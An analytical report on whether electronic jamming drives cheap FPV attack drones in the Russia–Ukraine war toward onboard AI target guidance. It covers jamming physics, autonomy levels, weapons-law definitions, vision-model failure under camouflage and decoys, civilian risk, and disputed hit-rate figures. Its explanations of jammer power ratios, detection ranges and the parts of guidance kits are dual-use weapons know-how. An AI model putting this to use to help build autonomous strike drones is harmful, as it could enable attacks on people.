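# Does electronic jamming push cheap drones toward onboard autonomy built on off-the-shelf AI?

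## Radio links, jamming and degrees of drone autonomy

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small, cheap aircraft whose pilot steers it by watching live video from a camera on its nose. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, both armies fly them into vehicles and trenches as single-use bombs. Ukrainian companies built more than 1.5 million of them in 2024, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study for which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and manufacturers. Their weak point is their dependence on radio. Electronic warfare, the use of radio energy to disrupt, deceive or locate an enemy's equipment, can cut the link between pilot and drone shortly before impact.

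One remedy for jamming is to let a small computer on the drone finish the attack, using the camera and a vision model (a neural network trained to find, classify or follow objects in images). Anyone can download capable vision models, and the computers are commercial products. So if jamming does push armies toward this remedy, other groups may come to use it too.

### The links a pilot needs

An FPV drone needs two radio links. The control link carries the pilot's stick movements from a hand-held transmitter to a receiver on the drone. The video link carries the camera's picture back to the pilot's goggles. Many crews still use analogue video because it is cheap and reliable, despite its poor picture. CSIS contrasts these drones with the DJI Mavic, a Chinese consumer model that stabilises itself. An FPV pilot has to correct pitch, roll, yaw and throttle by hand constantly, so even a short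 break in the control link can end the flight.

Some drones also carry a satellite-navigation receiver, which works out the drone's position from GPS or similar satellite signals. A pilot who steers by eye can manage without one, but a long-range drone flying a planned route to a refinery a thousand kilometres away needs it unless something else on board can determine its position.

Jamming means transmitting noise strong enough that the receiver cannot use the radio signal. It works against all of these links. Spoofing means transmitting a counterfeit signal that the receiver accepts as genuine. A spoofer can make a satellite navigation receiver compute a false position, so the drone flies to the wrong place. Jamming is easier to notice because the receiver loses its position fix.

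Links also fail without enemy interference. Hills and buildings block radio waves, so a drone diving toward a target behind a ridge may lose contact with its pilot. The pilot sees much the same static whether the signal is blocked or jammed. Instruments can be used to distinguish the two, because the received signal fades behind a hill, while under jamming the receiver picks up plenty of energy, little of it from the pilot. Accounts from the front seldom make this distinction, so some losses blamed on jamming may have had other causes.

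### Why the control link fails near the target

A radio signal spreads out as it travels, and in open space its strength falls with the square of the distance. Double the distance and a quarter of the strength remains. At the drone's receiver, the contest between jammer and pilot therefore comes down to a single relation:

jammer's strength ÷ pilot's strength = (jammer's power ÷ pilot's power) × (pilot's distance ÷ jammer's distance)²

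"Power" here includes any focusing by the antennas. Suppose that the pilot and the jammer have equal power, the pilot is 10 km from the drone, and the jammer sits beside the target. The jammer's advantage then grows as the drone approaches the target. When the drone is 1 km from the jammer, the ratio of distances is 10, and the jammer's signal is 100 times as strong as the pilot's. At 200 m the ratio is 50, and the jammer's signal is 2,500 times as strong.

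Received signal strength falls with the square of distance, so a weak jammer can overpower the pilot's signal if it is close to the drone. The signal from a jammer with a hundredth of the pilot's power matches the pilot's when the jammer is 1 km from the drone, and is 25 times as strong at 200 m. For the same reason, extending a jammer's reach from 250 m to 5 km against the same pilot, a factor of 20, takes 400 times the power.

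The video link's receiver is in the pilot's goggles, not on the drone. A jammer beside the target is about as far from the goggles as the drone is, so at equal power it has no advantage over the drone's transmitter. In theory, then, a pilot could lose the controls but keep the picture. Satellite navigation is far easier to jam, because GPS satellites orbit some 20,000 km up and a jammer can be only a few kilometres away.

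Jamming can be more or less effective on a real battlefield than the open-space formula predicts. As a drone descends, terrain weakens the distant pilot's signal but not the nearby jammer's. A link that hops between frequencies helps the pilot, because the jammer must spread its power across all of them or chase the signal. CSIS describes how several reconnaissance aircraft have dealt with jamming. The X2, a drone from the American company Skydio, used fixed frequencies and suffered badly from Russian jamming in 2022. The German-designed Vector scans for a clear frequency and switches to it. When the American firm Shield AI sent its V-BAT aircraft to Ukraine in the summer of 2024, it relied at first on frequency hopping and stronger links rather than full autonomy. Better radios are thus a real alternative to onboard AI, but all three aircraft are designed to return, and an expensive radio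 is harder to justify on a drone that is destroyed in its first successful attack.

### Local jammers and long-range jammers

According to CSIS, Russian units jam in two ways. Portable devices protect a valuable asset, such as a tank or a gun, by jamming within a radius of roughly 200–300 m. Long-range systems run on large generators and disrupt much wider areas. Ukraine's long-range drones have to cross a strip of electronic warfare systems about 60 km wide along the border. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said friendly jamming also frequently disrupts Ukrainian drones in shared airspace.

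When jamming covers only a bubble around the target, the pilot can find the target on the video feed from outside the bubble and hand over to the onboard computer, which flies the last few hundred metres alone. This works if the computer can lock on from farther away than the bubble reaches. When jamming also covers the approach, the link may fail before the pilot has seen a target to hand over to the computer.

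Which of these is typical is open to dispute. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), from the Institute for the Study of War, another Washington research group, reports that the chief executive of a Ukrainian drone manufacturer complained in the summer of 2024 that Russia placed its jammers along the front line and not near the target, so crews struggled to keep contact with their drones from launch onward. This is one executive's view of one summer, and jammer positions change. But if it holds widely, locking on to a target from outside the jammed area solves only part of the problem, and drones would need more autonomy than the last few hundred metres of flight require.

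### A ladder of autonomy

Drones can take over a pilot's work in stages, and each stage removes the need for some link.

The simplest form of autonomy is holding a course. CSIS describes a cruise-control mode in VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting system, that keeps altitude, speed and direction steady while the drone crosses a jammed zone. The pilot takes over again once the drone is through. This mode needs no vision model, but a drone flying blind cannot correct for wind or follow a lorry round a bend.

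A drone can navigate by camera instead of by satellite. Software can estimate the drone's movement from how the ground shifts between video frames, a method called visual odometry, or compare the view below with stored satellite images. Skydio's camera navigation at first worked only below 30 m because it detected too few visual features from higher up, but the company later extended it to 300 m. Ukraine's long-range drones follow routes of more than 1,000 waypoints, and on some of them an onboard computer matches the terrain below with preloaded maps. These drones can reach a place without radio, but deciding what to hit there is a separate task. An operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone known for strikes on Russian oil refineries, told CSIS that the final approach is mainly manual.

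At a higher level of autonomy, called terminal or last-mile guidance, the drone follows a target that a person chose. The pilot marks a truck on the screen, and the onboard computer keeps it in view and steers into it. The drone can still hit the truck if the control and video links both fail after that. But the pilot must see the target first to choose it.

At the highest degree of autonomy, a person sets the search area and perhaps the kinds of object to attack, and the drone chooses the target. It does this with target recognition software, which detects objects in sensor data and assigns them to classes such as truck or tank. ZIR System, a Ukrainian company that CSIS interviewed, is working toward drones that search a specified zone and attack what they find there without any communication. On the Russian side, the Institute for the Study of War cites reports from May 2025 of a drone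 that detects, classifies and selects targets by itself and needs no operator to authorise the strike. Those reports came from a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist and concern enemy equipment in test use, so they are better evidence of the direction of development than of a working capability.

### Where an autonomous weapon begins

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that can do this counts as autonomous even if a person supervises it and can override it.

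Semi-autonomous weapons fall below that line because they engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The directive explicitly includes terminal guidance onto a selected target in this category. Before the 2023 revision, the Council on Foreign Relations had already written that a weapon that waits for the right moment to strike a target a person designated in advance falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon.

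A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a "specific target group", but a particular model of tank does not. An operator who sends a drone after the column on a certain road has therefore selected a target. If the operator instead sends it into a zone to hit any tank of a given model, the software selects the target.

Homing munitions that lock on after launch still count as semi-autonomous if operators use tactics that make it likely that only the targets they selected will be in the seeker's view. A drone might lose its link, fly on to where the pilot last saw a howitzer, and attack the howitzer its vision model finds there. This seems semi-autonomous if the search area is small and the sighting is recent. If the area is larger or an hour has passed, the same drone running the same software is selecting its own target. The definition depends on intended use, which cannot be determined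 by inspecting the drone's hardware.

Autonomous weapons are legal in the United States, but senior officials must approve most of them before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons go through ordinary procurement. A former official from the office that rewrote the directive recalled in War on the Rocks that many people in the Pentagon had believed autonomous weapons were prohibited.

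Ukraine has no legal definition of its own for "autonomous". CSIS found that Ukrainian sources often use the word for any unmanned craft with some basic automatic function, so an "autonomous drone" in a Ukrainian press release may do no more than hold its course.

The US government, meanwhile, is reconsidering its own definition of autonomous weapons. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that (DefenseScoop, 2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The definition would then cover software that finds and ranks targets long before any drone takes off. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that a narrower change would be enough, but also starts from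 the complaint that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning.

Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a Senate committee draft from June that would require human supervision, a means of intervening or terminating, and records of how a system selected its targets. Jamming makes the first two requirements hard to meet, because an order to abort has to travel over a radio link, and a drone built to keep attacking without a link may never receive it.

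### One claim or four

The idea that jamming pushes cheap drones toward onboard autonomy built on off-the-shelf AI combines several claims, any one of which could be false even if the others are true.

The former official in War on the Rocks thinks jamming creates the demand for autonomy, arguing that AI-enabled weapons became necessary because remotely piloted systems were being disrupted. CSIS lists jamming as only one of four difficulties, along with the skill needed to fly FPV drones, terrain that blocks radio signals, and the challenge of hitting moving targets. If the other three are enough to create demand, the technology will spread even where there is no jamming.

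Onboard AI may not meet the demand for drones that can withstand jamming. It has to work on a cheap processor, with a poor camera, against an enemy who hides. The main alternative is the fibre-optic drone, which radio jamming cannot affect because its pilot controls it through a thin cable that unwinds behind it. Even if jamming creates strong demand, cable might meet more of it than software does.

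Only some of the components for onboard autonomy are readily available. Ukrainian developers build on open-source vision software, and ZIR System trained its model on public data and uses ArduPilot, a free autopilot program. But Ukraine's defence ministry keeps a large labelled collection of battlefield imagery and lets only vetted companies train on it. If good performance depends on data of that kind, "off-the-shelf" describes the software but not the training data, which is hard to get.

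Organised armed groups outside any state's military, such as insurgent movements and drug cartels, would probably find it easier to operate a drone with these functions than to equip one. CSIS reports that a Ukrainian soldier can learn to operate such a drone in between 30 minutes and a day, which suggests a low barrier to use, but that soldier receives a finished product. Fitting ZIR System's kit to a new type of drone takes from several weeks to a month, and an armed group without a supplier would have to do that work itself.

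## How onboard guidance works and where machine recognition fails

Terminal guidance repeats a cycle many times a second. The camera takes a picture, software locates the target in it, and the onboard computer sends a steering command. Each step can fail in its own way, and once jamming has cut the link, the pilot cannot correct the errors.

### From picture to steering command

CSIS divides target recognition into detection, classification and tracking. In detection, a vision model scans the picture for regions that may hold something of interest, draws a box around each one and scores how closely it resembles objects in the training images. Classification attaches a label, such as vehicle or person. Most current models detect and classify in one pass, and the software then discards every box that scores below a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but discards more real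 targets.

Tracking links the boxes from frame to frame, so the computer follows one truck instead of jumping to whichever scores highest at the moment. The computer steers by the target's position in the picture. A single camera gives the target's direction but not its distance. If the truck appears left of centre, it lies to the left of the drone's nose. The computer turns that offset into a command, the drone moves, and the next picture shows the remaining error. Wind and the truck's own movement appear as new offsets, which the next command corrects.

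A drone can steer this way without classifying its target. When the pilot marks a spot on the screen, simple software stores that patch of the image and searches each new frame for the area that matches it best. The patch could show a truck, a doorway or a shadow, and the software doesn't need a model trained on any of them. The patch grows and turns as the drone approaches, so the software has to keep updating the stored copy, and each update can take in a little background. If a truck passes behind a tree, the lock may settle on the tree with a match score that is still high.

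Recognising a class of object, such as trucks, requires a trained network. The network can find a truck again after it passes behind a tree, and it can reject the tree as a target. But it works only on things that look like its training images, and it can mistake one object for another of similar shape. A drone needs class recognition to find a target that no person has pointed out.

In combat footage published in late January 2024 and described by the Institute for the Study of War, a Russian Lancet-3 attack drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The drone's stored image patch could have drifted onto the background, or a classifier could have given the debris a higher score, but the footage alone is not enough to establish the cause. The Lancet's reported trouble with its lock dates from late 2023 and early 2024, so it is weak evidence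 about current products. However, in May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine-vision drones for almost two years said they had problems following moving targets.

Ukrainian guidance modules combine these functions in different ways. VGI-9 follows a point that the pilot selects on a video feed with an enlarged inset. The pilot can still adjust the drone's path if the link holds. CSIS reports that VGI-9 hits targets moving at up to 80 km/h, but not that it can hit a chosen weak spot on a tank. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, says it makes a module with a camera and a small computer board for about $50 to $100. In a demonstration for CSIS, the pilot flipped one switch when a moving truck came into view. One algorithm then followed the truck, another flew the drone, and a neural network kept refining the truck's outline.

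ZIR System's module, about the size of a bar of soap, searches for targets automatically. The company says the module recognises targets ranging from infantry and minivans to artillery and tanks, locks on from 1 km away, operates autonomously at up to 3 km and strikes with a precision of about 90 cm. Soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade have described a similar capability in the Bumblebee, a drone from Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), the Bumblebee's software picks out a particular target from a stored set, locks on and completes the attack with or without a pilot.

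### Finding a position from the ground below

A drone that attacks far behind the front must first reach the right area. Visual odometry estimates movement from one camera frame to the next and adds up these small steps. Small errors also add up, so the estimated position drifts away from the true one.

The drone corrects drift, the error that builds up in its position estimate, by matching its camera's view of the terrain to stored satellite pictures. Its computer searches the pictures of the area where the drone should be for the best match and uses that location as the new estimate.

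Scene matching is older than current AI. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, an investigation of Russian long-range weapons by the Ukrainian technology outlet AIN and the Molfar Intelligence Institute, notes that Tomahawk cruise missiles used it in the 1980s. Such systems now fit on far cheaper aircraft. In June 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry outlined how its drones use scene matching for attacks up to 200 km behind the front, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*. An operator flies the drone to a designated map square. The onboard system then takes over, works out the drone's position from roads, rivers and terrain, looks for military equipment and steers the final dive.

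Snow can hide the features that terrain-matching software needs, and open water and uniform fields have few of them. Terrain matching also cannot find a truck that arrived this morning, because the stored picture does not show it.

### What developers can download and what they have to make

General vision models are free to download, and so are the photo collections used to train most of them. One of the most widely used collections, MS COCO, contains 328,000 images with labels for 91 kinds of object, including cars, people, apples and clocks. ArduPilot, an autopilot program, controls the flight. Most developers run their software on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer board popular with hobbyists, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, which draws on interviews with more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts. The Vector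 reconnaissance drone carries an Nvidia robotics computer.

Labelled footage of the right kind is much harder to get. In 2022 the Avengers, a team in Ukraine's defence ministry, trained models on video from fixed cameras beside roads that Russian columns were using. When the Russians withdrew from the north, those models became much less useful. Drone footage showed vehicles from different angles and at different sizes and resolutions, so the team had to build a new collection. Volunteers and private companies helped label it, following common rules on things such as resolution and season.

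The team also keeps a separate set of images for testing, which includes tanks in unusual colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets. Without such a set, a developer can measure little more than how a model does on easy pictures. Controlling the data could therefore be a way to control the weapons, but only partially, because Ukrainian companies also train on war footage from social media.

Someone also has to make the parts work together, and a downloaded model doesn't include the system that does this. Brian Streem runs Vermeer, which makes drones for Ukraine that navigate by terrain matching. He told Euromaidan Press that the neural network is "one piece of 35 other things that need to work well". A drone developer in Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Walrus" expected the biggest difficulty to be the full control system, which has to interpret the video, track where the drone is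 and has been, and turn this into control signals.

Developers mostly choose small models trained for a narrow job, partly because they run faster. Video arrives at 30 or more frames a second, and if the model is slow, the drone steers using an outdated image. At 80 km/h, a drone travels more than 2 m in a tenth of a second. A stronger processor would help, but it would add weight, drain the battery faster and cost more on an aircraft that may fly only once. Small models are also quicker to retrain when the enemy changes how its vehicles look.

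Accuracy is another reason to use small models, according to CSIS. The Avengers found that several small models, each trained for one kind of footage, did better on drone video than one comprehensive model. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) reports a European test of public models on military footage in which the bigger models did better, but none of them had any military training. Size seems to help a general model handle unfamiliar images, while the Ukrainian models had been trained on images much like those they would process in use. The right training data can make up for a model's small size, which makes that data even more valuable.

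### How many pixels a target fills

How far away a model can recognise anything depends first of all on the camera. With a lens that has a 90-degree angle of view, the picture covers a strip of ground twice as wide as the distance. At 500 m that is 1,000 m from edge to edge. If the picture is 640 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 1.6 m, and a vehicle 3 m wide fills two of them. At 100 m it fills about ten. In general:

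pixels across the target = (picture width in pixels × target width) ÷ (2 × distance × tangent of half the angle of view)

For the same 3 m vehicle, four cameras give these results:

| Distance | 640 pixels, 90° | 1,920 pixels, 90° | 640 pixels, 30° | 1,920 pixels, 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 1 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| 500 m | 2 | 6 | 7 | 21 |
| 100 m | 10 | 29 | 36 | 107 |

The manufacturer who complained in May 2025 about moving targets also said that some FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 m. Geometry predicts this for a basic camera, because a target that covers only two pixels shows no turret, wheels or outline. "Jack", who programs AI drones for the National Guard, told Euromaidan Press that detection becomes unreliable when the target is only a few pixels in size.

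A drone has to lock on from outside the 200–300 m that a portable jammer protects. At 300 m the vehicle takes up three pixels in the basic camera's image, which leaves almost nothing to recognise. Following a patch of the image is easier, provided the target stands out from its surroundings. A pilot who knows from a reconnaissance drone that a dark speck on the road is a truck can mark the speck, and the software can follow it without identifying it.

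Better optics change the figures a good deal. Tripling the number of pixels across the picture triples the number across the target, and narrowing the view from 90 to 30 degrees, for example with an optical zoom, nearly quadruples it. Enlarging the picture on the screen adds no detail unless the camera records more than the screen displays. A narrower view covers less ground, so the target is harder to find, and the drone's shaking blurs the picture more. Extra pixels also require more processing. Good sensors are expensive, especially thermal ones, as Jack pointed out.

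ZIR System's claim to lock on from 1 km is therefore compatible with the complaint about 500 m only if the cameras differ, because the vehicle would be a single pixel on the same camera at 1 km. CSIS gives an average recognition range of 1 km in combat, up from 300 m earlier, and as much as 2 km in the best conditions. Such ranges require a better camera than the basic one. The industry appears to have drawn the same conclusion. The Fourth Law has merged with Odd Systems to expand its output of both autonomy systems and drone cameras, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *The Fourth Law та Odd Systems об'єдналися в єдину компанію*.

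### What tests from the air have found

Liezenga and colleagues, from research institutes and defence companies in several European countries, examined whether public models and civilian data are good enough for military use. They tested eight families of models, released between 2020 and 2024, on 3,316 frames of tanks, howitzers, armoured carriers, civilian vehicles and people. The footage is private, so no public model could have been trained on it. They scored the models by average precision, a figure out of 100 that combines how many of the real objects a model finds with how many of its detections are correct. In the basic version of the score, a detection counts only if its box overlaps the true one by at least half.

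On aerial footage, the best unmodified model scored 18.7. Further training on VisDrone, a public collection of drone pictures from Chinese cities, raised the best score to 27.1. Small objects, those with an area below 32 by 32 pixels, were the hardest. No model reached 10 on them in aerial pictures under a stricter version of the score. With the basic camera above, a 3 m vehicle reaches 32 pixels across only when the drone is 30 m away, which leaves little more than a second at 80 km/h. The same models did far better on large objects and passed 60 on large images of people.

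Some of the low scores overstate the problem. The scoring penalised models when they occasionally left a military vehicle's gun barrel out of the bounding box, although a weapon would still have found the vehicle. The aerial part of the test also used only 654 frames, all from one site in France. Even so, the researchers concluded that training on military footage remains crucial. Onboard guidance may well start from an off-the-shelf model, but without that training the model finds targets poorly.

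Weather and darkness make recognition harder. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), a study from Flower Mound High School, tested three detectors that search for missing people in drone pictures. It used images from two public search-and-rescue collections, altered to imitate smoke, rain, blur and other conditions. In clear pictures the detectors found between 75 and 89 percent of the people. When the light was cut to about a twentieth, comparable to a dim dusk, all three found nobody. On 300 real night pictures from VisDrone, one of the detectors found 2 of 759 people. Some of that failure may come from the change of scene, since the pictures showed lit city streets and the detector was trained on staged rescues.

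Under heavy motion blur, the detectors found 33 to 48 percent of the people in the first collection and almost none in the second. The blur grew with the size of the picture, and pictures in the second collection were about six times as wide. Most people in both collections were a similar size in pixels, so the smear was much longer relative to the people in the second. A shaking drone has the same difficulty with a distant target, and a figure for "performance under blur" means little without the size of the target.

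Fog impaired detection even more in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026). The detector looked for drones against the sky, an easier background than a field or a wood, yet its score fell from 95.6 in clear air to 4.8 in the densest artificial fog. Training on foggy pictures raised the score in moderate fog from 22.9 to 82.9. The study also cites earlier results by Munir and colleagues, in which the same type of detector dropped to 47.9 in torrential rain and 21.9 under heavy motion blur.

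Training on simulated conditions does not always carry over to real ones. Vinaykumar and Kamasani retrained their detectors on artificially darkened pictures, and recall (the share of people found) rose from zero to between 6 and 19 percent in the darkest artificial test. On real night pictures, the retrained detector found 4 of 759 people, compared with 2 before retraining. Thermal cameras do not depend on daylight, but they cost more.

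Reports from the front are consistent with the laboratory tests. An officer of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press in 2026 that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly failed to detect targets that sharp-eyed pilots could spot. The models had trained on plenty of footage of Russian tanks in fields. He considered better performance "just a matter of time". Merlin Hipp, founder of Lancelot Systems, a German company that works with Ukraine, was more confident. He said his company's model identifies Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty and that its next version would equal the best pilots. However, the percentages in his demonstration appeared beside vehicles the model had detected, so they do not measure how many it missed, which was the officer's complaint.

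### Camouflage and decoys

Unlike rain and darkness, an enemy adapts to a recognition model. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of camouflage against a detector that had learned 15 types of military vehicle from pictures without any camouflage. The detector's score, on a strict version of average precision, fell from 86.6 on plain vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged ones. It was 54.1 with branches and leaves and 60.4 with netting. The score fell less, to 75.4, with special coverings that reduce a vehicle's visibility in several parts of the spectrum, probably because they leave its outline intact.

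These pictures were taken close up from the ground, and the vehicles generally remained easy to see. The detector mostly got the type wrong, for example mistaking one tracked vehicle with a turret and a barrel for another. This matters less than the drop suggests for a weapon that may attack any armoured vehicle. From the air and at a distance, though, the detector would have to deal with camouflage as well as a shortage of pixels. Additional training raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9, so a developer who expects camouflage can recover part of the loss.

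Russian forces have tried to change how their equipment looks. Kateryna Stepanenko, who studies Russia at the Institute for the Study of War, told Euromaidan Press that they put different paint and tyres on their aircraft after Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, so that the planes would no longer match the stored images. Euromaidan Press also reports that Russian vehicles appeared in 2026 with high-contrast stripes like a zebra's. Neither report includes measurements of how well this works. A model that wasn't trained on images of the stripes may fail to recognise the vehicles, but training on such images may make them easier to detect, since few other things in a field have zebra stripes.

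Decoys exploit the opposite error, in which the software detects a target that isn't there. Both armies use inflatable tanks and fake guns. CSIS calls decoys one of the most pressing challenges for target recognition, yet it also says that AI software counters decoys that fool the human eye. Ukraine's defence ministry likewise says its long-range drones distinguish real equipment from fakes by shape, surface texture and heat.

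Heat can help distinguish a real tank from a plywood one, which has no warm engine, but decoy makers can imitate it. Российская газета's *Без права на ошибку* (2026), from the Russian government's newspaper, describes a drone operator's screen with several apparent targets, only two of them real. The others were heat sources, a plywood and canvas mock-up, and false radio emitters. In this story, a human operator tells them apart. Researchers are also trying other sensors. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) presents 3,726 sets of images from three kinds of sensor, with metal and plastic tanks as separate classes. An ordinary colour camera records little that distinguishes a metal tank from a plastic one with the right shape and paint.

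In November 2026, УНН's *росіяни почали розставляти манекени солдатів на ТОТ* reported that Russian troops were setting up false firing positions with mannequins of soldiers in occupied territory to distract Ukrainian drones with machine vision. *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) covered the same practice. Such decoys can be worth their cost even if they fool only some drones, because a drone that hits a mannequin can't then hit a soldier.

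### Civilians and soldiers who surrender

Failing to recognize a target wastes a drone, but a false detection can kill someone the law protects. In Vinaykumar and Kamasani's tests, simulated sun glare on water raised one detector's false alarms from 33 to 655 in a dataset containing 1,097 real people. A rescue team would lose time checking empty water because of these false alarms.

Even a correct label may not show whether a person is a lawful target. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians at all times. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that civilians are protected from direct attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Their protection therefore depends on what they are doing, sometimes over minutes or hours. A vision model of the kind in these tests assigns labels by appearance. It may correctly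 identify a person in a field with a long object on one shoulder without establishing whether that person is a soldier or a farmer.

Vehicle labels have the same limit. ZIR System's list of classes includes civilian cars and minivans, but soldiers also travel in ordinary vans, and the label doesn't show who is inside. Liezenga and colleagues, who did not intend their models for operational use, merged civilian and military vehicles into one class for their test and noted that a human operator would have to judge the threat. A drone without a link has no operator to do this at the moment of attack. A Russian Molniya drone that killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 had chosen its own target, according to a wreckage analysis cited by LB.ua.

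A military could reduce the danger by limiting the software to tanks and artillery, which civilians hardly ever operate. This is the strongest argument for letting software select targets, and human pilots watching poor analogue video make mistakes too. But the restriction depends on the classifier identifying these weapons correctly, and it does not protect civilians near a tank or a crew that has stopped fighting.

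Soldiers who clearly surrender, and those too badly wounded to fight, are also protected from attack. On this battlefield, a drone may well reach them before any soldier does. CSIS quotes a Russian prisoner who saw only drones, and no Ukrainian soldier, until he surrendered. None of the experiments described here measured how well a model recognises surrender. With the basic camera, a 1.8 m person at 100 m appears less than six pixels tall, which is too small to show raised hands reliably. At 20 m the person appears 29 pixels tall, but a drone flying at 80 km/h covers that distance in less than a second.

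Software that only follows a patch of the image makes no such check at any distance. The pilot judges the target at lock-on. At that speed, a drone takes 45 seconds to fly 1 km, long enough for a crew to climb out with their hands up. If a jammer has cut the control link by then, the pilot cannot break off the attack.

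## What operators and manufacturers report about hit rates

Ukrainian soldiers and companies report that onboard guidance makes drones hit their targets far more often, even though public vision models do poorly on small objects seen from the air. This can be true because in most of these drones a pilot picks the target and the software only has to follow it. The size of the improvement is much less certain. Guidance multiplies the hit rate by 1.4 to 8, depending on which published figures one compares.

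### The figures from CSIS

For its March 2025 study, CSIS spoke to Ukrainian military officials, frontline drone operators, and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. According to the study's summary, autonomous navigation, which here includes terminal guidance, raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, and crews often need only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

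Later, the study gives different success rates for drones without guidance. Operators told CSIS that most missions with cheap FPV drones succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots typically reach 30 to 50 percent. CSIS describes the gain from guidance as three- to fourfold. That is right if the rate without guidance is 20 percent, because a rise to 70 to 80 percent would then be a 3.5- to 4-fold gain. From 10 percent, the gain would be seven- to eightfold. For a skilled pilot, it would be between 1.4-fold (from 50 to 70 percent) and 2.7-fold (from 30 to 80 percent).

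The figure of eight or nine drones fits only the weakest crews. If every drone has the same chance of hitting, the average number needed for one hit is 1 divided by that chance, so needing eight or nine implies a hit rate of 11 to 13 percent. A pilot who hits 40 percent of the time needs 2.5 drones on average, fairly close to the "one or two" that CSIS gives for drones with guidance. Some targets take more than one hit to destroy, though, so crews may use more drones per target than these averages.

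An earlier estimate gives the same percentages for different groups. In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that the strike rate of most FPV units had fallen to 30–50 percent and that the rate for new pilots could be as low as 10 percent, according to a report carried by The Christian Science Monitor. The later account gives 30–50 percent only for the best pilots. This disagreement about ordinary crews affects the estimated benefit of guidance far more than whether guided drones hit 70 or 80 percent of the time.

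The same official named jamming as the main problem and predicted that FPV drones with AI could hit around 80 percent of the time. Eight months later, CSIS reported that they had achieved nearly that rate. CSIS says that interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on the numbers, but it provides no flight records to support them. The prediction may have come true. However, officials, soldiers and manufacturers talk to one another, so they could also have come to accept the forecast as fact without anyone counting launches.

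More formal interviews would help only in part. For *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army Research Centre, Molloy interviewed 38 people, coded the transcripts and labelled each quotation with a participant number, so readers can see whether three remarks come from three people or one. But a hit rate has to be counted, and unless someone kept a log, even a careful interview produces only the participant's impression of it.

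### What one hit costs

The cost of a hit in drones is the price of one drone divided by its chance of success. Suppose that a drone costs $500 and a guidance module adds $100:

| Success rate | Drones per hit | Cost per hit without module | Cost per hit with module |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6.7 | $3,333 | $4,000 |
| 40% | 2.5 | $1,250 | $1,500 |
| 50% | 2.0 | $1,000 | $1,200 |
| 75% | 1.3 | $667 | $800 |

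A crew that hits 15 percent of the time without the module spends about $3,300 per hit. If the module raises that rate to 75 percent, the crew spends $800 per hit and saves about $2,500. A crew that already hits 40 percent of the time spends $1,250 per hit, so reaching 75 percent with the same module saves it only $450 per hit, less than a fifth as much.

The guidance module adds a fifth to the price of a drone, so it lowers the cost per hit whenever it raises the hit rate by more than a fifth, for example from 15 percent to above 18 or from 40 to above 48. An army can therefore have good reason to buy the module without believing the 75 percent figure, which makes large orders weak evidence for that figure.

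### One team's flight records

In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), Jakub Jajcay reports that, by his own count, 43 percent of his FPV team's sorties succeeded, meaning the drone hit the intended target and exploded. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served for six months in 2024 and 2025 as a volunteer on the team, which flew ordinary radio-controlled drones in the Donbas.

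This agrees well with the official's figure of 30–50 percent for most units, and poorly with CSIS's 10–15 percent for most missions. However, the team also turned down requests when weather, technical faults or interference made a hit impossible. Jajcay puts the success rate at 20–30 percent with those requests included, which means that 30–53 percent of requests never led to a flight. Two honest crews with identical results could therefore report rates that differ by twice the supposed effect of a new radio, just because one counts refusals.

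About a quarter of the drones also had a fault that kept them from taking off, most often in the radio receiver or the video transmitter. Crews repaired some and stripped others for parts. If they could repair none, 100 drones would give 75 flights and about 32 successes. At Jajcay's price of about $500 per sortie, each success would then cost about $1,550, compared with about $1,160 counting only the drones that flew.

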